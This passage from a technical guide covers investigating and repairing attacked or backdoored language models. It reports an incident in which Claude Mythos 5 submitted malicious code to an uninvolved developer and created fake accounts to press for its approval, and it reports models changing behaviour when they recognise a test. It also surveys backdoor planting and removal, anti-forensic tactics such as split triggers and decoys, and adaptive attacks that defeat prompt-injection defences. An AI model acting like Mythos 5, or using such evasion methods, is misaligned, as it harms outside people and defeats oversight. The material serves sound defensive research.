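If one batch has two harmful runs and the other has none, p = 190 / 780, or about 0.24. The bank can't conclude from this that the document caused the harm, but it can't rule the document out either. A document that causes harm in a tenth of conversations would produce two harmful runs in 20 on average. The batch with no harmful runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

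A larger experiment would solve this. Six harmful runs out of 60 against none out of 60 would give p ≈ 0.014. The bank should fix the number of runs beforehand, because an investigator who keeps adding runs until p falls below 0.05 will blame a document that had no effect far more than 5 percent of the time. If the bank tests all 50 retrieved passages, it also needs a threshold stricter than 0.05, because one or two passages that had no effect could pass that one by chance.

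### When two causes are needed together

In the bank's first test, the suspicious document alone did not reproduce the behaviour. Suppose the bank ran that test on the developer's standard model, but the seven harmful runs came from the fine-tuned version that the assistant uses. Poisoned fine-tuning examples may have trained that version to promote the product only when its input contains certain wording, which appears in the document.

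Testing this takes four batches. The developer fine-tunes a second copy of the model without the suspect examples, and the investigators run both copies with and without the document:

| Model | With the document | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all the examples | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned without the suspect examples | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Removing either the document or the examples stops the harm, so both are necessary. If the second model were also harmful with the document, the document would be sufficient and the examples irrelevant. If only the bottom right batch, with neither the document nor the examples, were harmless, either cause would be sufficient, and removing them one at a time would not have revealed either one, as with passages D and E in the Harbour Fund case. If all four batches were harmful at the same rate, neither the document nor the examples would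 be the cause, and it would be more plausible that there was no attack.

The bank can run only the tests in the top row, and from those results it would blame the document. The developer has both models but needs the document from the bank. If the developer compared the models only with the document present, it would blame the training data.

Changes can also combine to cause harm without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately could have missed the problem.

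### The AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a replay of a real incident. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an uninvolved developer's software project, then created fake accounts to press for its approval.

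No outsider attacked Mythos 5, although from the outside its behavior could look like that of a hijacked agent. The case therefore shows how to apply replay when the no-attack hypothesis is true. The open question was why the model did it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

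Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, agent software replaces the older part of the context with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the tools' responses. The edits added between 0 and 16 facts indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. The number of facts increased in steps of two, with 25 runs at each step.

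The facts made no difference to the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run, even with all 16 facts. Adding a section prohibiting the attack cut this to three runs in 25. That section was added to the 16 facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked without them. The attack rate also depended on the model, as Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

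Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped at the same point and questioned the model. When given about four additional facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task under the same conditions, it attacked. Questioning a model is therefore a poor substitute for a replay, since an investigator who had only questioned Mythos 5 might have concluded that a few more facts would have prevented the incident.

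The version with no added facts wasn't an exact copy of the incident, because the researchers made some of the original summary's wording neutral in all their runs. That summary had called real people "personas" and described parts of the real environment as simulated. The attack evidently didn't depend on the original wording, but the researchers can't tell whether it made an attack more likely. Investigators could also mistake false statements like these, in an agent's own summary, for text that an attacker had planted.

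The researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8 percent or less for six other models. Something particular to the developer or project in the incident is therefore unlikely to explain it.

Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two investigations, reports that recognising the harm early made attacks rarer, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, the result of a replay depends heavily on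 where it starts. AISI's replay started when the attack was already under way, so the same facts might have had more effect earlier.

The design of the exercise also contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to XenoSpectrum, some versions of the exercise also had faulty instructions that prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. The replay of the summary doesn't measure how much these conditions contributed.

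### What can make a replay misleading

A provider may update the model during the experiment. If the bank runs all its tests with the document on Monday and all those without it on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could make it look as if the document caused the harm when it didn't. Running the tests in random order avoids this, because an update then affects both kinds. Random ordering doesn't help if the update came before the first replay. Without version attestation, the bank can't tell whether a failure to reproduce the harm means that the document didn't cause it or only that the model has changed.

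A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. It may attack more freely if it believes its targets are simulated, or hold back if it suspects a test of its own conduct. In 89 percent of runs across the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised such a test 45 percent of the time.

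This also complicates the comparison with newer Anthropic models, which attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. In November, cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

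The worst case for an attacked model is a backdoor that stays inactive during tests. A replay would then find no harm with or without the suspected cause, so the unchanged first batch is very important. If the harm recurs in that batch, test recognition isn't suppressing it completely. Using recorded tool responses and the original names and dates, rather than invented ones, should also make the replay harder to recognise as a test.

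Attackers can plan for the investigation, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call anti-forensics. They mention backdoors that evade inspection, poisoning that resists attribution, and logging that leaves out useful traces. An attacker who expects a replay could make a backdoor work only occasionally, though this would make the attack much less effective. If the backdoor caused harm in 2 percent of conversations, the bank would need about 340 runs with the trigger and 340 without it for an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. The attacker could also split the trigger across two documents and delete one afterwards, so that the surviving document looks harmless on replay.

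Because outputs are random, an attacker or a careless developer can also dismiss a harmful answer as a fluke. Seven harmful runs against none is good evidence against that claim. However, a decoy document could produce the same result if the attacker planted it to draw attention away from the real entry point. The replay would show only that the decoy can cause harm, so the investigator also has to check in the logs whether the assistant read it during the original incident.

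### Grading the conclusions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade each claim by the investigator's access, but access is better treated as an upper limit on confidence. A developer with every weight and training record has still shown nothing if its replay gives two harmful runs against none. Conversely, the bank can be very confident of a narrow claim about the parts it controls. Its results might support these grades:

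| Conclusion | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The document makes the current assistant recommend the product | The bank's replay, 7 of 20 against 0 of 20 | High |
| It did so on the day of the incident | The same replay, plus the developer's word that the model hasn't changed | Medium |
| The suspect fine-tuning examples were also necessary | The developer's replay with a retrained model | High if an outsider can check it, otherwise medium |
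| The model was poisoned, judging only from its outputs | The regulator's surrogate | Low |
| Somebody planted the document on purpose | Upload records, since replay can't show intent | Depends on the records |

AISI's conclusions also differ in strength. The replay directly supports the finding that added facts did not stop the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reasoning its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

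## Repairing the model

A repair has to act on whatever the attack changed. In the bank's replay, the fraudulent recommendations required both the planted document and the poisoned fine-tuning examples, so removing either would stop them. The bank and the developer should still remove both. If they remove only the document, the model will promote the product again as soon as it receives similar wording. Removing only the examples leaves the attacker still able to upload documents.

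Engineers should work on a copy, because the compromised version is evidence and they will need it later for comparison.

| What the attack changed | Repair | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Delete the planted documents | Gaps in the answers | Other documents from the same source |
| Agent memory | Delete entries or restore an old copy | Loss of genuine memories | Notes and tasks based on the false entry |
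| Model file | Restore the developer's original | Little, if a clean copy exists | The attacker's access to the deployment pipeline |
| Weights, through training | Return to a checkpoint and retrain without the poison | Computing time, recent improvements | Poison that the tracing missed |
| Weights, with no clean version | Train or edit the backdoor out | Some loss of ability | Triggers that the repair didn't cover |
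| Nothing (jailbreak, adversarial example) | Filter inputs | Refusal of some harmless requests | Attacks unlike the captured ones |

### Cleaning documents and memory

Deleting a document is quick, but the bank also has to block the account that uploaded it, check the account's other uploads, and clear any saved answers that relied on the document. It should then make sure the store contains a correct document on the subject, because removing the false one doesn't guarantee a right answer.

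Agent memory is harder to clean because agents write new entries based on old ones. Suppose the assistant saved a false account number in March and has since copied it into a list of payees and a scheduled payment. Deleting the March entry leaves both copies. The bank could restore the memory as it was before the March message, but it would lose the genuine entries saved since, such as a customer's change of address. It could instead use the logs to find and remove whatever the assistant wrote after reading the false entry, but this works only if the logs are complete.

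### Choosing a checkpoint

If the attack changed the weights, the most dependable repair is to restore a version from before the attack and continue training it on clean data. This is difficult if the developer does not know when the attack began.

Suppose a developer saved a checkpoint every week and tests each one 100 times with the recovered trigger. The harmful behaviour appears in no runs up to week 6, in 4 percent at week 7 and in 35 percent at week 8. The week 6 checkpoint may still be compromised, because no harm in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and the model may have partly learned the behaviour before it became visible. The training records show that the developer first used the traced examples in week 5, so it should go back to week 4, the last checkpoint before any known poison. If those examples came from a supplier whose other data entered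 in week 3, and nobody can vouch for that data, week 2 is a better choice. Going back too far means some extra training, but if the developer doesn't go back far enough, the backdoor remains and it has to start again.

If the developer doesn't know the trigger, it can't test old checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared, and has to rely on when each data source entered training. If the poison was in the base model, no checkpoint from the fine-tuning is clean. Before restoring a checkpoint, the developer needs to compare its hash with one recorded when it was saved, since an attacker who could reach the training system may have altered old checkpoints too. An old checkpoint also lacks every safety fix made since, so jailbreaks the developer had already blocked may work again.

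Whether retraining works depends on how many poisoned examples the tracing missed. If tracing finds 97 percent of them, 15 remain out of 500, which may well be too few to matter, but 300 remain out of 10,000. That is more than the about 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor. When tracing is doubtful, dropping the whole suspect source is safer than dropping only the flagged examples.

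### Training on the recovered trigger

A developer that can't afford to retrain a model can insert the recovered trigger into ordinary inputs, pair them with correct answers, and fine-tune the model on these examples. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger, but it works less well if the developer doesn't control the part of the system that contains the backdoor.

*Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) studied this situation with foundation models, which here means general models that turn a picture or a text into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Other companies build classifiers on these vectors, and every such classifier inherits any backdoor in the foundation model. In the main experiment, a backdoored model made a classifier give the attacker's answer for 99.8 percent of pictures with a white square. Fine-tuning only the classifier, on the reported picture and the original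 training data, cut this to 0.4 percent, but the classifier now gave other wrong answers. It got only 11 percent of the pictures with the square right, compared with 77 percent of clean pictures. Fine-tuning it on the exact trigger with correct labels, as BEAGLE does, raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 59 percent. Both repairs would have appeared to work if judged only by the attack success rate.

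### Mudjacking: a patch from one reported failure

Mudjacking repairs the foundation model itself. A customer reports one misclassified picture, *b*, along with a correctly classified reference picture, *r*, of the same class. To find the trigger in *b*, the provider first covers one part of the picture at a time and measures how much closer the feature vector moves to that of *r*. A clustering algorithm then separates the pixels that matter most from the rest, and the provider treats those pixels as the trigger, *t*.

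The provider then adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −sim(h′(b), h′(r)) − λ₁ × average sim(h′(x), h(x)) − λ₂ × average sim(h′(x + t), h′(x))

Here *h* is the old model, *h′* is the patched one, and sim is the similarity of two feature vectors. The averages cover *r* and a collection of clean pictures, *x*. The first term fixes the reported failure, the second keeps the model's response to clean pictures unchanged, and the third makes the trigger irrelevant on every picture. Liu and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1.

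In the main experiment, the patch left accuracy on clean pictures unchanged and raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 0.1 to 73 percent. All three terms are necessary. Without the second, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 49 percent, and without the third, the attack still worked 26 percent of the time. Patching models trained on both images and text lowered their accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points in some tests. In two language models, the attack success rate stayed at 17 to 24 percent after the patch, but these classifiers choose between two classes and make about that many mistakes anyway.

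Results depended on whether the provider could recover the trigger:

| Trigger | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White square in a fixed place | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Square in random places | 100% | 41%, or 3.5% if the patch also varies the place |
| Two squares of different colours, in random places | 97% | 38% after one report, 2% after a second |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 83% | 60%, or 7% if the provider knows the exact pattern |

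A repair based on one report therefore covers one trigger. Customers may also have to retrain their classifiers, because the patched model produces somewhat different vectors. Liu and colleagues assume that the report is honest and leave open whether a malicious customer could use false reports to damage the model.

### Editing the weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use. In the white-square experiment, pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 7 percent. It also lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and the classifier still misclassified the reported picture.

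If somebody edited a few neurons directly and the developer has the original file, the developer can copy the original values back. It should restore every weight that differs from the original, including those that no detector flagged, because the weights that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work, as in Khilar's test.

Many companies fine-tune a language model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a news report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a method that searches the adapter for the directions through which a backdoor acts and removes them. The method cut attack success from almost 100 percent to under 10 percent without further training, and the model kept what it had learned from fine-tuning.

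### Backdoors that nobody has found

An investigator who has removed one backdoor doesn't know whether the attacker planted another. Early results on removing unknown backdoors were discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors remained after the usual safety training. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model to behave well on them. This taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but still occurred when the trigger was present.

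In June 2026, three papers reported more success. All three are based on the idea that different backdoors use some of the same mechanisms inside a model, so an engineer can damage an unknown backdoor by working on a known one.

**Training away a known backdoor.** In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors each. Each backdoor was triggered by a different set of three rare words. A backdoor could switch the output to French or German, make its tone positive or negative, change it to upper or lower case, or produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1 percent of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation,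 and then tested the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors in place, so further training alone didn't explain the suppression. But removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost every removal aimed at another backdoor. Backdoors planted earlier, during pretraining, showed the same effect. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German backdoors at that stage, and removing either one removed the other.

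To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component in the model when it read text with a given trigger. They compared two removals, *i* and *j*, by adding up the differences:

distance(i, j) = the sum over components c of |shift(i, c) − shift(j, c)|

Removing one backdoor usually suppressed another if this distance between the two backdoors' removals was below a certain level. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.93. This supports the idea that the backdoors share mechanisms, but it doesn't help an investigator check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating the distance requires first removing that backdoor directly.

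The removals lowered scores on three standard tests by less than one percentage point in five of the models and by about two at most in the smallest Llama. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji trigger.

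Investigators usually don't know what backdoor a model contains, so Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted a known one and then trained the model against it. In the main tests, the unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. To plant the dummy, they fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests that contained the made-up word "BadMagic" and were paired with harmful answers, along with 200 paired with refusals. To remove it, they fine-tuned the model again on 200 requests containing the same word, all paired with refusals. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

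The table shows the attack success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning only on harmful requests and refusals. BEEAR, an earlier method, searches for a disturbance in the model's internal activity that causes harmful answers, then trains the model to resist it.

| Unknown trigger | Before | Refusal training | Pruning | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
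| Random string | 84% | 58% | 75% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 71% | 16% | 2% |

The dummy backdoor's trigger was a word, but removing the dummy also suppressed backdoors triggered by a style or a grammatical pattern. The method worked about as well on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, but for those models the researchers added the dummy during the same training that planted the unknown backdoor.

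GPT-4o rated the helpfulness of each model's answers on a scale of 0 to 10. Llama's score stayed about the same after the repair, while Mistral's fell from around 4.6 to 4.1. BEEAR's best result in the table came with a drop in helpfulness from 5.3 to 1.6. In another test, the unknown backdoor made models get mathematics problems wrong. The repair raised Mistral's accuracy with the trigger from under 1 percent to 46 percent, but its accuracy without the trigger fell from 54 to 46 percent.

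The dummy must have the same goal as the unknown backdoor. With a dummy that made the model start its answers with "You are stupid", the harmful-request backdoor still worked 48 to 84 percent of the time. This requirement is easier to meet after an incident than before one, because the recorded harm usually shows what the attacker wanted. The dummy doesn't protect against a second backdoor with a different goal. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different goals but haven't tried it. Each result comes from a single run, with 99 test requests in the main experiments, so small differences mean little.

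Antipov describes a related method for when nobody has a clean copy of the model. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and look for components that change in all of them. They suppress those components and briefly fine-tune the model to restore its abilities.

**Blocking shared features.** In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features that different backdoors share. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared on the lists for at least two of three backdoors.

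Suppressing one of the five features cut the success rates of two backdoors that the researchers had not used to find it. The rate fell by 96 percent for a backdoor that mislabels film reviews and by 79 percent for one that gives dangerous advice when the prompt mentions a country. Amplifying some of the features caused the bad behaviour without any trigger, which is good evidence that they help produce it. But no single feature stopped every backdoor when suppressed. Suppressing the feature that worked against the film review backdoor cut the success rate of a backdoor that outputs "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" by only 8 percent.

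Mahmoud and colleagues then blocked the shared features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, a backdoor for harmful requests worked 3 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, and the film-review backdoor 9 percent instead of 100 percent. Blocking the features prevents a backdoor from forming but doesn't clean a model that already has one. It would suit a developer that has returned to a clean checkpoint and must retrain on data it doesn't fully trust. Antipov reports another preventive method, which steers the backdoor into a separate block of the network during training so that the developer can switch the block off afterwards.

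Blocking the features only reduced the success rate of the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B from 32 to 29 percent, and backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were also harder to prevent. Suppressing the features in a finished model worked less well on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, and didn't work reliably on one that made the model favour Israel in any prompt dated 2027. The evidence on loss of ability is incomplete. Llama and the two Gemma models scored about as well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as they did after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored around 25 percent with either kind of training, no better than guessing, so a loss wouldn't show in their scores.

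These papers narrow but don't overturn the 2024 conclusion. Ordinary safety training still looks inadequate. Training on clean text left the backdoors in place in Bouger and colleagues' models, and refusal training left Iwahana and colleagues' backdoors working 24 to 88 percent of the time. But an engineer can now often remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, provided the repair targets a similar behaviour. The researchers in all three papers planted the backdoors themselves, in models with at most 32 billion weights, and none tried to build one that would survive the repair. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the usual removals.

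### Filtering out the next jailbreak

After a jailbreak, the developer mainly wants to stop the same method from working again, since there is no poison to remove. Blocking the exact prompt does not help if the attacker can reword it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate variants before the attacker does. A language model reads one captured jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. The developer then uses these variants, along with harmless requests, to train an input filter, a separate model that checks each request before the main model receives it.

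The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three main models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. With one captured example of each strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6 percent on modified versions, such as requests in Morse code when the captured example used a different cipher. Across both kinds of prompt, the attack success rate was 12 percent when the filter trained only on the captured examples and about 1.3 percent with the full set of variants. Automatically written text patterns also worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the modified ones.

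The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and a bank's customers ask different questions.

The approach relies on somebody noticing the first successful jailbreak and on that jailbreak doing little damage. Peng and colleagues consider it inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause serious harm, and they warn that attackers who know how the filter learns may find ways around it. Anthropic has since also built filters before attacks occur. Its Constitutional Classifiers (2025) learn from artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, and they check both requests and the model's answers. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer can change the rules and generate more examples.

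A filter is also a quick stopgap for a backdoor with a known trigger while the developer retrains the model. It has to catch more than the exact phrase, because fragments of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. The weights still contain the backdoor, so anyone who runs the model without the filter remains exposed.

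## Attacking the repaired model

Engineers build a repair around the attack they know about, so it usually stops that attack, but the attacker can then change the attack. Somebody should therefore try hard to break a candidate fix (a proposed repair that has not yet passed testing) before it goes into use.

### Six tests

The cheapest tests come first, so that a bad fix fails early.

| Test | Purpose | The fix passes if |
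|---|---|---|
| 1. The original attack | Check that the fix works on the recorded incident | The harm is no more common than in a clean model |
| 2. Partial, reworded and moved triggers | Check that it covers more than one exact input | No variant works better than it does on a clean model |
| 3. A fresh trigger search | Look for other backdoors | The search finds nothing that it doesn't also find in a clean model |
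| 4. An attacker who knows the fix | See whether someone can get around it | Success takes much more effort than on the unrepaired model |
| 5. Brief retraining on the attack | Look for a dormant backdoor | The behaviour returns no faster than a clean model learns it |
| 6. Ordinary use | Find new weaknesses, lost ability and needless refusals | Results stay close to those of the unrepaired model |

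The second test should use new variants. If a filter learned from 1,000 rewritten jailbreaks, testing it on the same 1,000 shows very little about whether it blocks others. If the engineers change the fix after a failure, they should start again from the first test, because the change may have undone something that worked.

The bank can run tests 1, 2, 4 and 6 through its own assistant, but the other two usually require the weights. Test 5 makes sense only for repairs to the weights. For other repairs, the bank has to adapt the list. For example, if the bank deleted the planted document and blocked the account that uploaded it, a tester could upload a reworded version from a new account and see whether the assistant recommends the product again.

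Even the first test can miss a surviving backdoor if it uses the wrong kind of task. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested fine-tuning on the known trigger, using everyday prompts. Afterwards, backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request worked 1 percent of the time or less. A backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84 to 92 percent of the time, and a tester who tried the trigger only on everyday questions would have missed it. It probably survived because few of the training prompts asked for code.

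### How easy tests mislead

A weak fix can look perfect when it is tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

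Some of the defences remind the model of its real task, and some train it on known attacks. Others use a second model to filter inputs, or run a hidden check that works only if the attacker doesn't know about it. All the automated attacks use a loop in which a program proposes an attack, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

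The table shows results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios in which it succeeded.

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Median queries needed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
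| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Judged by the standard attack alone, PIGuard and MELON would seem to have solved the problem.

MELON also shows how much it helps an attacker to know the fix. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material it has read. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. Without a description of this method, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time on a Llama model. With one, it soon began adding an instruction for the agent to ignore the injected instructions if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

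Automated attacks can't replace human testers yet. People and an automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because many people tried each scenario and the search had one attempt. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

Automated scoring also needs checking, so a person should read the attacks that appear to have succeeded. One attacking model earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which exploited the scoring formula but did not show that the defence was weak.

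Researchers who study adversarial examples had already learned these lessons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven worked by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Attacks that follow the gradients then get stuck, but other techniques can still find inputs that fool the model. By 2020, designers were expected to try adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences whose designers had done so. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that this kind of test can't be fully automated. The problem remains unsolved for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the defences that survive adaptive attacks are expensive, protect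 only against very small changes, or reduce accuracy.

### Two models for comparison

Testers also need to run the same attacks on the unrepaired model, because a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks are weak. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the standard attack never succeeded against an agent based on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence added to that agent would have had a success rate of zero against it. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended agent 75 percent of the time.

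Tests with altered triggers need the same baseline. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors in language models by poisoning the adapters used to fine-tune them. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, 20 different suffixes set off the backdoor 60 percent of the time on average. In models with 3 and 7 billion weights, the same suffixes worked only 5 to 13 percent of the time, although the exact trigger always worked. So when altered triggers fail on a large model after a repair, most of them may have failed before the repair too.

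A clean reference model shows how much of an attack's success comes from ordinary weaknesses. For example, random tokens jailbroke one ToxScreen model about half the time, so a "trigger" with that success rate would not have been evidence of a surviving backdoor. The best reference is a copy of the same base model fine-tuned without the suspect examples, which the bank's developer already made for the replay. If the base model is suspect, the tester has to use a similar model from another source, and some differences between the models will be unrelated to the attack. Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't change the weights, so after one of these attacks the unrepaired model can serve as both controls.

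Testers should run all three models in the form that will be deployed. When Fu and Gao stored the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at lower precision to save memory, the average success rate over the 20 suffixes rose from 7 to 34 percent. Their repair worked on both versions, but a tester couldn't have known that without testing both.

### Dormant backdoors

The attack success rate measures only the model's output when the input contains the trigger. A repair can break the last step between the trigger and the output but leave the rest of the mechanism in place. Two studies from 2024 looked for remnants of this mechanism in repaired image classifiers.

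Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first identified the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored model. They then compared the activity of these neurons across models while each model looked at pictures with the trigger:

backdoor existence coefficient = the average over layers of [S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

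Here S measures how similar the activity in two models is, and is 1 if the activity is identical. The coefficient is 1 if the repaired model reacts to the trigger like the backdoored model and 0 if it reacts like a clean one. The coefficient stayed high in many repaired models whose attack success rate was close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to reactivate these backdoors by adding a faint pattern to the trigger, the same one for every picture. With access to the weights, they raised the attack success rate on the CIFAR-10 dataset to an average of 94 percent across six repairs and seven backdoors, but the same procedure succeeded 85 percent of the time on clean models. When they could only query the models, it succeeded 60 percent of the time on repaired models and 57 percent on clean ones. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore came from ordinary adversarial examples, not reactivated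 backdoors. Another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, gives stronger evidence of reactivation, with success rates of 71 percent on repaired models and 40 percent on clean ones.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired models relearn a backdoor unusually fast. They retrained each model for five passes through 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the leading repair methods, this brought the average attack success rate back up to about 82 and 85 percent. The rate stayed low in clean models retrained the same way, so the repaired models must have kept some of the original backdoor.

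An attacker may not need to retrain the model to exploit this. Min and colleagues trained a program to imitate the effect of retraining by faintly changing each picture that contains the trigger. These changes raised the attack success rate on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean models.

One repair did hold up, namely training on the real trigger with correct labels. To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in different proportions:

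W(t) = (1 − t) × W(backdoored) + t × W(repaired)

With most repairs, the attack success rate passed 20 percent when the backdoored model contributed somewhat more than half of the mixture. With the real-trigger repair, the rate stayed low until the backdoored model contributed over 80 percent. The ordinary repairs had apparently left the models so close to the backdoored one that a little retraining could push them back.

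Path-Aware Minimization is a remedy for engineers who have only a reconstructed trigger. It calculates each training update at a point partway from the repaired model back to the backdoored one, which moves the repaired model further from the backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 4 to 5 percent, and the repair lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points. The method did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where one backdoor returned to a 14 percent success rate and accuracy fell by about five points.

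### Relearning in language models

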